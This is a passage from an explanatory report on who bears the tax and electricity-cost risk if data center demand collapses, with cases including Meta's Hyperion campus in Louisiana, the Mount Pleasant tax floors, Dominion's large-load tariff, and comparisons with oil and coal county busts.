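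Microsoft can also recover 42 percent of the property tax on its new buildings, but only after the district has paid all its other obligations, according to Racine County's *Microsoft Data Center Campus*. If tax revenue fell short, Microsoft's rebate would be the first payment to stop.

From 2028, the two guaranteed minimums will total $2.8 billion of value. The village conservatively projects that the whole district will be worth more than $2.5 billion by the time it closes, in 2049 at the latest. So if both companies honored their guarantees, the village could collect about as much tax as it expects even if they built nothing more.

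The village was lucky that Microsoft came, but this did not rescue the budget in the first years. Microsoft's first data center there was not due to open until 2026, and by then Foxconn had made two payments required by the floor.

### Who owns Meta's site in Louisiana

Richland Parish, Louisiana, has much less protection. The parish, Louisiana's version of a county, has about 20,000 residents and is among the poorest in the state. Meta is building its Hyperion data center campus there. The company announced the project in 2024 at a cost of $10 billion and has since expanded it to more than $50 billion.

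Laidley LLC negotiated the local tax deal and signed the power contract. It was a Meta subsidiary until October 2025, when Meta formed a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. The funds own 80 percent of the venture and Meta owns the rest, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025). The partners agreed to pay about $27 billion for the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. Much of that money came from bond investors.

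Meta leases the whole campus back for four years at a time. Susan Stevens Miller (2026) told Louisiana's utility regulators that the joint venture now owns Laidley and that Meta could leave as early as 2033. She was writing in *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC*, a filing for two groups that opposed the project's power plan.

Meta has also given the joint venture a capped guarantee of the campus's value, as tenants with short leases often do. Meta says the guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations. Richland Parish would not receive any of the money it pays out.

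Other data centers use similar financing. Meta has a second venture with funds managed by the investment firm BlackRock for a campus in El Paso, Texas, also with an 80–20 split and a first lease of four years, according to Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet*. Blue Owl has also invested in a $3.4 billion data center project in Abilene, Texas, alongside Oracle and OpenAI, the Alliance for Affordable Energy (2026) reports.

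### What the parish would receive if Meta left

Under the Northwest Louisiana Finance Authority's *Economic Development Financing Term Sheet* (2024), a non-binding outline for the final agreement, Laidley would make payments in lieu of property tax for 30 years, starting around September 2027. It would pay 40 percent of the normal tax on land and buildings at first, and 20 percent once it had invested $10 billion. It would pay nothing on servers.

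The lower rates depend on jobs. To get the best rate, Laidley and its affiliates need 500 full-time jobs in Louisiana by the end of 2034, with pay averaging 150 percent of the state average, according to *Louisiana Hands Meta a Tax Break and Power for Its Biggest Data Center* (2025). If they miss the target for two years in a row, their payments rise the next year. A shortfall of more than half would bring back the full tax on everything, including servers.

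The $1 billion site from the earlier examples has a normal first-year tax bill of $15.5 million at the rates used there. The table applies Hyperion's percentages to the same site and assumes its land and buildings lose half their value when it empties.

| Situation | Land, buildings and power equipment | Servers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site full, job target met | $0.85 million | none | $0.85 million |
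| Site full of new servers, jobs 20 percent short for two years | $1.16 million | $4.05 million | $5.2 million |
| Site empty, first two years | $0.43 million | none | $0.43 million |
| Site empty, third year onward | $2.1 million | none | $2.1 million |

The penalty is harshest on a company that stays but hires too few people, because its servers become taxable, while a company that leaves takes its servers with it. If Meta moved out at the end of 2033, Laidley would miss its job target in 2034 and 2035 and owe the full tax from 2036, when there might be no servers left to tax.

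Even so, the parish could collect more tax from the empty site than from the busy one. The full tax on half the value would be 50 percent of the tax on the whole value, while the busy site pays only 20 percent. But Laidley would have to pay that larger bill after losing its only tenant. The joint venture that owns Laidley has no assets beyond the data center, according to testimony that Miller cites. The term sheet names no guarantor and sets no minimum payment. It also has no clawback, so the parish could not recover the tax it had waived in earlier years. The negotiators may have added such protections to the final agreement, but without them Meta would owe the parish nothing for the empty buildings.

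The parish's claim might also be weaker than an ordinary property tax bill. Dannie Garrett, a lawyer for a development board in another parish, told WBRZ that under Louisiana's payment-in-lieu deals, the company typically gives its property to a public body, which makes the property tax-exempt, and leases it back. The company then owes a payment under a contract instead of property tax. Whether the parish would be paid before the bond investors would depend on the lease and loan documents.

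### The money Richland already has

Richland's most immediate risk is a halt in construction. The parish collected $19.3 million in sales and use taxes in the year to July 2024 and $21.3 million in the year to July 2025, according to Richland Today's *Meta site impact felt in Richland Parish*. It then collected $42.9 million in nine months, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the Pelican Institute's *For the Children?*. Meta made a separate tax payment of $22.4 million in May.

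At that pace, the parish would collect about $57 million in sales tax over a full year. If construction stopped and sales tax fell back to its 2025 level, the parish would lose about $36 million a year, or 63 percent.

The schools have spent some of the money on bonuses, which the district can stop paying without cutting anyone's salary if the money stops. Teachers received up to $50,000 and other school employees $17,000, according to KPEL. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* attributes the bonuses to sales tax from construction.

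The second phase may bring in less sales tax per dollar spent. Meta will pay no state or local sales tax on most of its costs, including servers and construction materials. It also negotiated another payment in lieu of taxes, which cuts its property tax by 60 percent if it creates 300 well-paid jobs by 2032, and by 80 percent once it reaches 500.

### Other ways to share the risk

Stafford County, Virginia, has an agreement with Amazon that runs until 2051 and holds the tax rate on equipment in qualifying buildings to $1.25 per $100, with reimbursements, according to Potomac Local. That was Prince William's rate before its increases. In a contraction, Stafford could not make up for lost revenue by raising the rate on Amazon's servers. Supervisors already complain that the sites Amazon uses offer residents "almost zero upside."

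Some features of the agreement would limit the county's losses. It applies to Amazon rather than strictly to the sites, so another company that took over a building would probably pay the ordinary rate. The county expects to pay back about $8.8 million in fiscal 2028 and $21.1 million in 2035, and these repayments would presumably fall if Amazon's taxes fell. But the county has not reported any minimum payment from Amazon.

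The developer Hut 8 is building a data center in West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, and Garrett expects its payments to the parish to reach as much as $90 million a year. The parish agreed to take $10 million early, including $5.3 million for the school board, and to repay it without interest from the first regular payment, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *West Feliciana is getting a $10M advance from Hut 8*. That payment is due in July 2027. If Hut 8 stopped building before then, the parish might have to repay the advance from its other revenue.

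The largest tax breaks can last for decades. Fortune (2026) reported a Good Jobs First estimate that Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a 50-year abatement worth $4 billion and another $4 billion in tax breaks over 35 years. A 50-year deal lasts through about ten generations of servers. A local government that signs one cannot improve its terms even when companies are competing for sites.

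| Deal | Period | What the company pays | Floor | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foxconn, Mount Pleasant | 2023–2047 | Normal property tax and a special assessment | Tax on $1.4 billion | Foxconn, an affiliate and a mortgage |
| Microsoft, Mount Pleasant | From 2028 | Normal property tax, with a possible 42% rebate | Tax on $1.4 billion | Microsoft |
| Meta's Hyperion, first phase (2024 outline) | 30 years | 20–40% of normal tax on real property, nothing on servers | None | Laidley only |
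| Amazon, Stafford County | Until 2051 | Equipment tax at $1.25 per $100, with reimbursements | None reported | None reported |

### How common are these protections?

Nearly half of state tax subsidies for data centers do not require any new jobs, according to Good Jobs First. Where job targets exist, they offer local governments little protection early in a bust, because a data center that stops buying servers still needs technicians and can still meet its target.

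Floors and guarantees are harder to count because the deals are hard to find. Only 11 states disclose which companies receive tax breaks. *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a search for contracts that set out what a developer will give the community. The researchers found only one that was fully signed and publicly posted, in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, and had to file public records requests for some of the others. Companies and officials often negotiate under non-disclosure agreements, so residents may not learn that a deal lacks a floor until after officials have signed it.

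The federation has since compared ten signed agreements. Many focus on money, using abatements, exemptions or payments in lieu of taxes to attract the company. Lancaster's agreement also covers what happens to the site when the data center closes (decommissioning), but it leaves many details to plans the developers will submit later. The people interviewed knew of no closures, so nobody can yet tell how well such clauses work.

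### Why companies resist a floor

Meta wants to be able to leave Hyperion. It says its four-year leases there give it "long-term strategic flexibility," which a floor would limit by making it pay for decades for a campus it no longer used. Meta made a similar promise to the joint venture's investors, but they were putting up billions of dollars and could refuse to invest without it. The parish could offer only land, tax breaks and permission to build, which other places could offer too.

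A company can also argue that a floor is unnecessary when the public has not borrowed anything. Mount Pleasant needed one because it had debts to repay. Meta says it will spend $1 billion on roads, water and wastewater systems in Richland, so the parish may have much less to borrow for. This is a good argument against a floor sized to cover debt, but it is weaker if the parish hires staff or cuts other taxes because it expects the payments to continue.

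If a deal set a minimum payment, a developer that rents to others would still owe it after the tenant left. Lenders might then charge more or ask the tenant to guarantee the payments too. A short lease makes this worse, because the developer could owe 25 years of minimum payments with only four years of rent under contract.

Microsoft's deal suggests that a company will accept a floor when it badly wants the site. Mount Pleasant already had land and infrastructure, and Microsoft planned to invest billions of dollars there, so a floor of $1.4 billion would cost the company nothing if it built what it had announced. The village had also recently dealt with another company that did not build what it had announced.

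Louisiana's officials have also asked for more since the Hyperion deal. The Northwest Louisiana Finance Authority's *Economic Development Financing Term Sheet* (2025), a standard offer for other hyperscale sites, limits the tax break to 25 years instead of 30 and starts the penalty for missing job targets after one year instead of two. Companies would generally pay 40 to 65 percent of the normal tax on buildings, and replacing old servers would not count toward the investment required for a lower rate. But the offer still waives all tax on servers and has no minimum payment, so a parish using it would collect more if the data center succeeded but would have no guaranteed revenue if it sat empty.

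The local tax deals also don't cover the power plants that utilities are building for these sites. Louisiana regulators were due to vote in December 2026 on the utility Entergy's plan to supply the larger Hyperion (Alford and Jacobs, 2026, *Who pays if Meta bails on $50B Richland Parish project?*). If Meta left, Entergy's other customers could face costs even if the parish government did not.

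## Who pays for power plants and lines if the demand does not last?

If Meta left its Louisiana campus, most of the tax loss would fall on Richland Parish. The power plants that Entergy is building for the campus could cost people across much of the state, because a utility charges all its customers for its plants and lines. These costs would come more slowly than the tax losses and could last for decades.

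### How a plant ends up on household bills

In much of the United States, one company has a monopoly on selling electricity in its area, and a state commission decides how much that company may collect each year. According to *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), this total covers running costs, taxes, yearly repayment of what the utility spent on plants and lines, and a return to lenders and shareholders on the part of that spending it has not yet recovered.

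Suppose a utility builds a $3 billion gas plant for a data center and recovers the cost evenly over 30 years, plus a 7 percent annual return on the unpaid balance. In the first year it collects $100 million of the cost and $210 million of return. If the data center has a 15-year contract that covers these charges, other customers pay nothing extra during that time. When the contract ends, $1.5 billion of the cost is still unpaid. If the data center then leaves and nobody else needs the plant, the other customers owe $205 million in year 16 and $2.34 billion over the remaining 15 years. If the utility serves a million households and they pay half of such costs, the average household's bill rises by about $8.50 a month at first.

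The $1.5 billion is a stranded cost, the unpaid cost of a plant or line whose intended customer left or never came. This cost would be larger if the data center paid the same amount every year, as on a mortgage, because the early payments would go mostly to the return.

| Length of contract | Unpaid at the end, if repaid evenly over 30 years | Unpaid at the end, with equal yearly payments at 7% |
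|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 83% | 94% |
| 12 years | 60% | 81% |
| 15 years | 50% | 73% |
| 20 years | 33% | 57% |

The plant would usually still be worth something, because the utility could use it to serve new customers, retire an older plant early or sell the power to other utilities. A bust would weaken all of these options, since other data centers would probably be cutting their demand at the same time.

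A utility can also lose money when a customer leaves, even if it built nothing for that customer. If it has $3 billion a year in fixed costs and sells 60 billion kilowatt-hours, each kilowatt-hour has to bring in 5 cents toward those costs. If data centers that bought a quarter of the power closed, each remaining kilowatt-hour would have to bring in 6.7 cents. Growth can have the opposite effect. Bertolacini and colleagues cite research showing that rising demand tended to lower a state's average electricity price from 2019 to 2024.

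### Who owns the debt

The commission can make shareholders of an investor-owned utility such as Entergy absorb some of a stranded cost. Commissions usually do so only if the utility spent the money imprudently, which is hard to show once they have approved the plant. The settlement that cleared Entergy's first three plants for Meta entitles the company to a reasonable opportunity to recover its prudent construction costs, according to Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025). Logan Burke, director of the Alliance for Affordable Energy, a consumer group that opposed the plants, told News From The States that the commission has not historically forced Entergy to "eat the losses."

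A city utility or a rural cooperative has no outside shareholders. It borrows, and its customers repay the debt through their bills. Many cities also move part of their utility's income into the general fund, so the cost of a plant or line that is no longer needed could reduce the city budget as well as raise bills.

Central Washington had a small version of this problem with cryptocurrency miners, companies that run rows of computers to earn digital coins. They came for cheap hydropower from public utility districts, which residents own. In Grant County, where Microsoft has data centers in Quincy, miners asked for more power than the whole county was using. In 2018 the county's utility district put them in a separate class for "evolving industries" and charged them more, partly because their business might not last. Miners sued and lost in federal court.

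Giga Watt, a bitcoin miner in neighboring Douglas County, filed for bankruptcy in November 2018, after the price of bitcoin had fallen by about three-quarters in less than a year. The local utility district was among its creditors. The district had not built a power plant for Giga Watt, so residents had little to lose. A city that had borrowed to build one could have been repaying the debt for another 25 years.

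### What large-load tariffs require

A large-load tariff sets special rates and contract terms for very large power users. DELTa, a database of these tariffs, listed 77 in 36 states by March 2026. According to CoBank, a lender to rural cooperatives, the database shows 20 tariffs approved in 2024 and 53 approved or proposed for 2025. Another tracker run by the research company Halcyon had 264 filings by August 2026, but it also covers factories and other industrial customers.

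Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, an economics consultancy, studied 55 of the tariffs in a 2026 brief and found 18 common terms, according to Utility Dive (2026). They called eight of the terms "established" because more than two-thirds of tariffs had included them since before January 2025. These include a minimum contract length, a minimum bill and collateral. They called exit fees only "emerging", along with upfront payment for studies, deadlines for reaching full demand, conditions for shrinking a contract, and "hold harmless" clauses, which make the customer cover any gap between what it paid and what it cost to serve.

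The **minimum contract** sets how long the customer must keep paying. Tariffs proposed before 2025 required an average of five years, and those proposed since then require an average of 12. Even a 12-year contract leaves 60 percent of a plant's cost unpaid if the utility recovers the cost evenly over 30 years. Entergy Louisiana's standard tariff for large industrial users has a five-year minimum, so Meta's longer commitments come from its own contracts.

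The **minimum bill** is what a customer owes even if it uses little or no power. GS-5, the tariff that Virginia regulators approved for Dominion Energy's largest customers, charges them for at least 85 percent of the line capacity and 60 percent of the generating capacity they reserved. The minimum bill is the most useful term if a data center stays open but runs at half capacity.

**Collateral** is cash or a bank guarantee that the utility can take if a customer stops paying. Under GS-5, a company with a good credit rating must post enough to cover most of its first year's bills, and a company with weaker credit may have to post more than a year's worth. This protects the utility against a late payment or a short dispute, but covers only a small part of a 14-year contract.

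GS-5 charges an **exit fee** to a customer that leaves early, which requires it to pay the minimum charges for the 14-year contract period upfront. It can avoid some or all of this by finding another company to take over its capacity. It can also give back up to 20 percent of its capacity for free with three years' notice, or up to 50 percent if it finds a replacement.

**Upfront payments** are the safest for everyone else, because the utility doesn't have to recover the money later. Meta, for example, pays directly for the substations and lines that serve only its campus. Utilities rarely ask a customer to pay upfront for a whole power plant.

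### A test of Dominion's tariff

Bertolacini and colleagues at the consultancy Energy and Environmental Economics (E3) calculated the net cost to Dominion if it built plants and lines for a 100-megawatt data center that never opened. Under the previous tariff, the cost would be $415 million in 2025 dollars, with later payments discounted. Under GS-5, it would be $57 million, or 86 percent less. E3 estimates that the $57 million would add $0.000042 to the price of a kilowatt-hour, or about 4 cents a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours.

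CloudHQ, a data center company, paid for the study and reviewed it before publication. E3 says the conclusions are its own. In the study, if the data center does open, it pays $836 million over the life of the equipment and costs $799 million to serve, a net gain of $37 million for the system. With more expensive power sources, the system has a net cost of $92 million, and with cheaper ones a net gain of $166 million.

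The 86 percent figure depends on the customer paying its exit fee. A hyperscaler probably could, but a developer that went bankrupt because its tenants had left might pay only the collateral it had posted. The loss would then be much closer to $415 million.

E3 also tests only one site at a time. If Dominion built for 50 planned sites of 100 megawatts each and none of them opened, E3's figures would imply a net cost of about $2.9 billion. The same household would pay about $2.10 a month, compared with about $15 under the old tariff. Together, those sites would be about as large as Virginia's whole data center load in 2024. E3 calls its one-site case the "absolute worst-case scenario" because Dominion could offer the spare capacity to someone else, but in a national bust fewer customers would want it.

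*Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026) cites a projection that rising demand across Virginia could add $14 to $37 a month to a household's bill by 2040, after inflation. This is consistent with E3's result for one site, because a data center can pay for its own plants and still raise the price of power for everyone. A bust would prevent some of the increase if Dominion could cancel plants before building them.

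In Mississippi, large customers sign individual agreements with the utility Entergy. *In the Dark*, by the consultancy Synapse Energy Economics, questions the savings that Entergy promises from data centers. Synapse recommends standard rules for contract length, minimum charges, exit fees and collateral. Customers and regulators could then check published rules instead of relying on each negotiation.

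### Entergy's plants for Meta

The clearest example of what is at stake is in Louisiana, where the Public Service Commission approved three gas plants for Meta's campus in August 2025 over the objections of environmental, consumer and industrial groups, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). In March 2026 Entergy and Meta announced seven more. The ten plants would add more than 30 percent to Louisiana's generating capacity, according to Shreveport-Bossier Journal's *Entergy Louisiana, Meta announce massive expansion agreement* (2026).

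| | First agreement | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plants | Three, 2,262 megawatts | Seven, 5,278 megawatts |
| Estimated cost | $4.4 billion, up from $3.9 billion | More than $15 billion, with batteries and lines |
| Length of power contract | 15 years, with up to three 5-year extensions | 20 years |
| Promised savings for other customers | $650 million over 15 years | $2 billion over 20 years |
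| Status | Approved in August 2025 | Commission vote due December 16, 2026 |

Customers would save because Meta would help pay for costs they already bear, such as repairing storm damage and strengthening the grid. Entergy expects the two agreements to lower customers' storm charges by about 10 percent. It has since raised its estimate of total savings to more than $2.8 billion. The company says the first money from its data center agreements has begun to reduce bills (Entergy 2026).

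While the contracts last, Meta's minimum charges should cover most of the cost of the plants. The charges include the yearly repayment of construction costs, the return to Entergy's investors, fixed running costs, taxes and insurance. This protection is substantial and would continue even if Meta used less power.

### The dispute over what happens afterward

Entergy says Meta is "fully supporting and funding" the ten plants "through its contract term." Its critics worry about the years after that. Catherine Kunkel, an energy consultant who testified for two groups opposed to the first three plants, pointed out that Entergy had looked at only the first 15 years when it checked whether Meta's payments covered its costs. Kunkel (2025) recommended a 25-year contract, closer to the life of the plants. Entergy later agreed to more customer protections in a settlement with the commission's staff,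 Walmart, the Sierra Club and a renewable energy association, but the contract stayed at 15 years.

The expansion has the same problem on a larger scale. Entergy will recover the cost of four plants over 20 years and the cost of the other three, in Pointe Coupee Parish, over 32 years. Even if those three opened on the day the contract began, about $2.2 billion of their $5.8 billion cost would remain to be recovered over the 12 years after it ended. Entergy expects to have recovered about 75 percent of the cost of all seven plants and the batteries by the end of the contract. *Meta Hides Data Center Info* (Arbaje, 2026) puts the remaining 25 percent at about $3.4 billion. Arbaje works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which is opposing Entergy in the case, but the 75 percent is Entergy's estimate.

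For comparison, Entergy Louisiana collected about $3.3 billion a year from all its customers when Kunkel testified. The unpaid balance would also be larger than the $2 billion in savings that Entergy promises from the expansion.

Entergy's own estimate is much more optimistic. It expects $30.4 billion of revenue from the expansion over 20 years and $28.5 billion of costs, a gain of $1.9 billion. If Meta leaves when the contract ends, the gain falls to $991 million. The drop of about $0.9 billion is far less than the $3.4 billion still unpaid, presumably because Entergy expects the plants to be useful to other customers. Entergy made a similar assumption about the first three plants, arguing that if Meta left, they would replace plants it would otherwise have had to build.

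The two sides disagree mainly about whether Louisiana will need the power in the late 2040s. If it does, customers will get plants that Meta has mostly paid for; otherwise, they will pay for plants that nobody needs. Kunkel calculated that the benefit from the first agreement would become a net cost if demand grew more slowly than Entergy forecast. In a lasting AI bust, Amazon's planned data centers near Shreveport might not need the power either.

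Even without a bust, a 3.5 percent rise in costs would wipe out the $991 million gain if Meta left after 20 years. The estimated cost of the first project has already risen by more than 3.5 percent, and Hawkins reports in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* (2026) that one of the project's plants is over its original budget.

Meta could also end the new contract early. Arbaje says Entergy could then ask to treat the plants as "retained generators" and charge its other customers for what remained unpaid. Entergy would have a reason to ask, because it earns a profit on plants it keeps. According to testimony for the opponents, customers would seem to bear all the financial risk of any plants Entergy retained. The opponents want the commission to decide in advance that shareholders would share that risk.

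Meta's four-year lease on the first campus doesn't shorten the power contract, so Laidley LLC should still owe the minimum charges for the full 15 years if Meta moved out. But the commission refused to investigate how Laidley's new outside owners could affect customers, according to *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe*, a statement by Earthjustice, the law group that represents the opponents.

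The commission also has limited control over the contract. The 2025 settlement says that approving the plants did not mean approving the contract's terms. Entergy claims it can change those terms without permission, although it has to notify the commission.

Some of the information needed to settle the dispute is secret. An administrative law judge ordered Meta to hand over documents on its jobs, investment and demand for power, but the commission overruled the judge, and the opponents have taken that decision to court (Arbaje (2026), in *As Entergy pushes to fast-track 10 new gas plants for Meta*). In other filings in early December, groups asked a judge to stop the vote on the seven plants, arguing that the commission adopted its fast-track process without telling the public (Hawkins (2026), in *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

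### Costs that the contracts leave out

Some costs are not in the data center's contract, so a minimum bill or exit fee can't recover them. Entergy's first application included a transmission line from Mount Olive to Sarepta and an upgraded substation, at a cost of nearly $550 million. Entergy planned to charge its share to all its customers, and the calculation showing that Meta's payments would cover its costs excluded the project. If Meta left, all customers would still be paying for the line.

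Entergy charges all customers for gas through a single fuel clause, which also covers major maintenance and the fees that reserve space on pipelines. Maintenance alone would cost about $10.3 million a year at each of the seven new plants, or about $72 million a year in total. Meta's payments under the clause depend on how much power it uses, and its minimum charges don't include them. If the campus ran at half capacity, Meta would pay less toward the fixed maintenance and pipeline costs, and other customers would pay more.

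In Virginia and much of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, households also pay for capacity through auctions run by PJM, the region's grid operator. The auctions pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. The main price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26, an increase of roughly $88 million a year for every 1,000 megawatts a utility has to cover. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) attributes part of the increase to growing demand, mainly from data centers. A large-load tariff doesn't protect households from this, because the higher price applies to their own share of capacity as well as the data center's. E3's test of GS-5 leaves out recent swings in these prices.

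A bust would probably lower capacity prices, but only from the next auction, since PJM sets them in advance. The private companies that own most of the power plants in states such as Pennsylvania and Ohio would then lose the most, because they sell into the market and can't bill households for a plant that nobody needs.

Customers get no such relief from the cost of transmission lines. PJM spreads part of the cost of the largest new lines across its whole region, so a household in Maryland may help pay for a line that serves data centers in Virginia. Utilities recover that cost over several decades, even if the data centers stop using the power.

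## Would a data center county fall as far as an oil or coal county?

When oil and coal counties lost their main industry, they lost jobs as well as tax revenue. Shops then lost customers and some families moved away, which reduced tax revenue again. A county that depends on data centers as heavily as Loudoun does could lose about as large a share of its budget as a typical coal county, and sooner. But it would probably lose far fewer jobs, because data centers employ few people once construction ends.

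### Oil counties after the 1980s bust

High oil prices set off a drilling boom in the American West in the 1970s, and it collapsed in the 1980s. In *Resource booms leave regions worse off once they fade out*, Jacobsen and Parker (2016) compared western oil counties with nearby rural counties that had no oil, using yearly data from 1969 to 1998. At the height of the boom, income per person in the oil counties was more than 10 percent above its earlier level. After the bust, it settled about 6 percent below where it would have been without the boom.

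Unemployment payments, a rough measure of job losses, rose as soon as the boom peaked. They were still above their pre-boom level when the data ended in 1998.

High wages in the oil fields squeezed other local employers, and farm profits fell during the boom. But Jacobsen and Parker think the long slump had more to do with residents having invested in trades and equipment that only a drilling boom could use. Someone who had borrowed to buy a truck for hauling drilling supplies, for example, might have found no other work for it. Workers and business owners were also slow to leave, even as wages and profits fell.

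Jacobsen and Parker judged that the oil counties had arguably come out ahead over the boom, the bust and the years afterward. *Are Resource Booms a Blessing or a Curse?* (Jacobsen, Parker and Winikoff, 2023) found a worse result for the people who lived through it. The study followed the same households from 1969 to 2012, so it didn't confuse changes in who lived in a county with changes in how its residents were doing. The boom and bust together arguably reduced lifetime earnings for people under 55. Including older people makes the total positive, but only because the boom led them to retire later.

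A 2019 conference version, also titled *Are Resource Booms a Blessing or a Curse?*, estimates these effects in dollars for households of prime working age. Their taxable income was about $4,400 a year higher early in the boom and $6,900 higher at its peak. The losses, which lasted longer than the gains, were about $6,700 a year during the bust and, on weaker evidence, $7,000 a year through the 1990s.

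*Dutch Disease or Agglomeration?* is more optimistic, finding that counties with one standard deviation more oil and gas than average had real wages about 1 percent higher over 1969 to 2014, and that their manufacturing grew during booms. This and the earlier result can both be true. The longer period includes the recent shale boom, when new drilling methods revived some oil regions. Average wages also leave out people without a job, whereas income per person falls when people are out of work.

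### Coal counties' budgets

*Revenue at Risk in Coal-Reliant Counties* (Morris, Kaufman and Doshi, 2020) examines three of the counties that depend most on coal mining. Some of their coal revenue comes from ordinary property tax on the mines, and some from severance taxes, which states charge on minerals as companies extract them and then partly share with counties.

| County | Population | Coal's share |
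|---|---|---|
| Boone, West Virginia | 22,000 | About a third of county revenue (2015) |
| Campbell, Wyoming | 46,000 | About 59% of the value that the county taxes (2016–17) |
| Mercer, North Dakota | 8,000 | Up to half of general revenue (2016) |

In Boone County, the number of mines fell from 31 to 11 between 2012 and 2017, and coal output fell by 70 percent. The county government's property tax revenue halved, and its total revenue dropped by 38 percent. That drop is larger than coal's one-third share of revenue in the table, probably because coal had supplied a larger share before the decline began.

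The county cut back trash collection, and three of its ten elementary schools closed in 2015. Bankrupt coal companies left $8 million in property tax unpaid that year. In 2016 the state passed an emergency bill to cover a $9 million gap that one bankruptcy had left in school funding.

Campbell County had saved more. Its taxable value fell by almost a third in two years, from $6.2 billion to $4.2 billion. County officials said reserves, fairly new buildings and an early retirement offer to staff had made the adjustment as painless as possible. The county also had to sue to collect most of the more than $20 million in taxes that one bankrupt producer, Alpha Natural Resources, owed.

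Morris and colleagues compared coal output and local revenue in 27 coal counties from 2012 to 2017. Each 1,000-ton drop in output was associated with a loss of about $812 in revenue the following year, counting school and special districts as well as the county. At that rate, a county with average output would lose about $18.6 million, or 20 percent of its revenue, if mining stopped completely. This assumes that revenue falls no more per ton when the last mine closes than when the first does, which is probably optimistic once shops start to close and house prices fall.

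Job losses in Mingo County, West Virginia, suggest how far that damage can spread. Coal mining employed more than 1,400 people there at the end of 2011 and fewer than 500 five years later. Over the same period, total employment fell from 8,513 to 4,878. The county lost roughly 900 to 1,000 mining jobs and about 2,700 others, or nearly three for each mining job. Some of those other jobs might have disappeared anyway, and the figures cover employment rather than tax revenue. But they are consistent with the warning in *The Risk of Fiscal Collapse in Coal-Reliant Communities* (Morris, Kaufman and Doshi, 2019) that counting only coal's direct payments to a county will almost certainly understate what it could lose.

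### Borrowing against one industry

Debt makes a fall in revenue harder to absorb because the payments stay the same. Mercer County borrowed $3.5 million to expand its courthouse and jail and will be repaying it until 2036. Coal taxes supplied about $3.3 million of the county's roughly $7 million in general revenue in 2013. The document for investors listed theft, natural disasters and employee injuries among the county's risks, but did not discuss what would happen if coal declined.

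Morris and colleagues checked seven bond issues in Mercer and Campbell counties. Only two of the documents mentioned that rules on carbon emissions could significantly affect the facility involved, and none explained what a collapse in coal would do to the surrounding community. Rating agencies have since downgraded two of the seven, partly because of their exposure to coal. Coal counties also usually lack a guaranteed minimum payment like the one that protected Mount Pleasant.

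Loudoun expected to pay about $342 million on its debt in 2028, or 10.5 percent of its $3.25 billion general fund. If that fund shrank by a quarter, the same payments would take 14 percent. Loudoun could manage that, but it would have to spend less on schools or services, or raise taxes.

### How many jobs a data center brings

How far the local economy would fall in a data center bust depends on how many jobs the data centers supported. Economists published several estimates in 2026, ranging from no gain to thousands of jobs per county. Companies choose places that already have power, fiber cables and often a growing economy, so a county with data centers might have gained jobs without them. Each study tries to account for this in a different way.

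In *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, a May 2026 draft, Bahar and Wright used data on about 770 facilities to identify 93 counties that got their first large data center between 2008 and 2024. They compared each county with a synthetic control, a mix of counties without data centers, weighted to match its employment history before the opening. They estimated that six years after the opening, the data center had raised private employment by 4 to 5 percent, or about 4,400 jobs in the median county.

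The researchers have since revised their results sharply. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* uses about 1,500 facilities and compares places that got a data center with places where a company announced one and then canceled it. Over the first decade, jobs rose 56 percent in data processing and 43 percent in telecommunications, but wages did not change. In a typical county, the increase comes to only 100 to 200 jobs. That figure seems to come from the gains in data processing and telecommunications, while the earlier 4,400 covered all private employment. Even so, the May draft had found a gain of about 500 jobs in the information sector alone.

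Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, used a shift-share design to predict how much data center business each county would attract, regardless of how its own economy was doing. They started with two old features that made a county attractive to the industry: its distance from long-haul fiber cables and its share of the country's college-educated city residents in 1980. They multiplied these by the growth of data center revenue in China and other foreign countries, which no American county could have caused.

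Alvarez and colleagues found that a 2.7-fold rise in a county's cumulative data center revenue raised total employment by about 3.9 percent between 1995 and 2020. When they compared counties only with others in the same state, the estimate fell to 2.6 percent and they could no longer rule out zero effect. Their method is also open to doubt because it relied on a measure of graduates in 1980, and places with many graduates then have probably done well for reasons unrelated to data centers. In a later version, they replaced that measure with one based on terrain that made long-distance cable routes cheap to build, and still found lasting job gains.

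*Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) compared counties before and after their first data center with similar counties that had none. Employment rose about 0.9 percent in the first three years and 3.5 percent in the longer term. Wages eventually rose 5 percent.

*Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, by the economist Hicks, compares Texas counties by quarter from 2000 to 2024 and finds no net gain in jobs from data centers. New jobs in data processing came with losses elsewhere in the information sector. The only clear gain was about 195 jobs in nonresidential building construction for each data center that opened.

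| Study | What the data center counties are compared with | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Bahar and Wright, May draft | A mix of counties with the same job history | 4–5% more private jobs after six years |
| Bahar and Wright, updated in Brookings | Places where companies canceled a data center | 100–200 jobs in a typical county |
| Alvarez and colleagues, May version | Counties where old features predicted less data center growth | 3.9% more jobs for each 2.7-fold rise in data center revenue |
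| Yue and Zeng | Similar counties without data centers | 0.9% in three years, 3.5% later |
| Hicks | Other Texas counties | No net gain except about 195 building jobs per opening |

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement is about timing. Yue and Zeng's 0.9 percent covers the first three years, and their longer-term figure is close to the 4 to 5 percent in Bahar and Wright's May draft.

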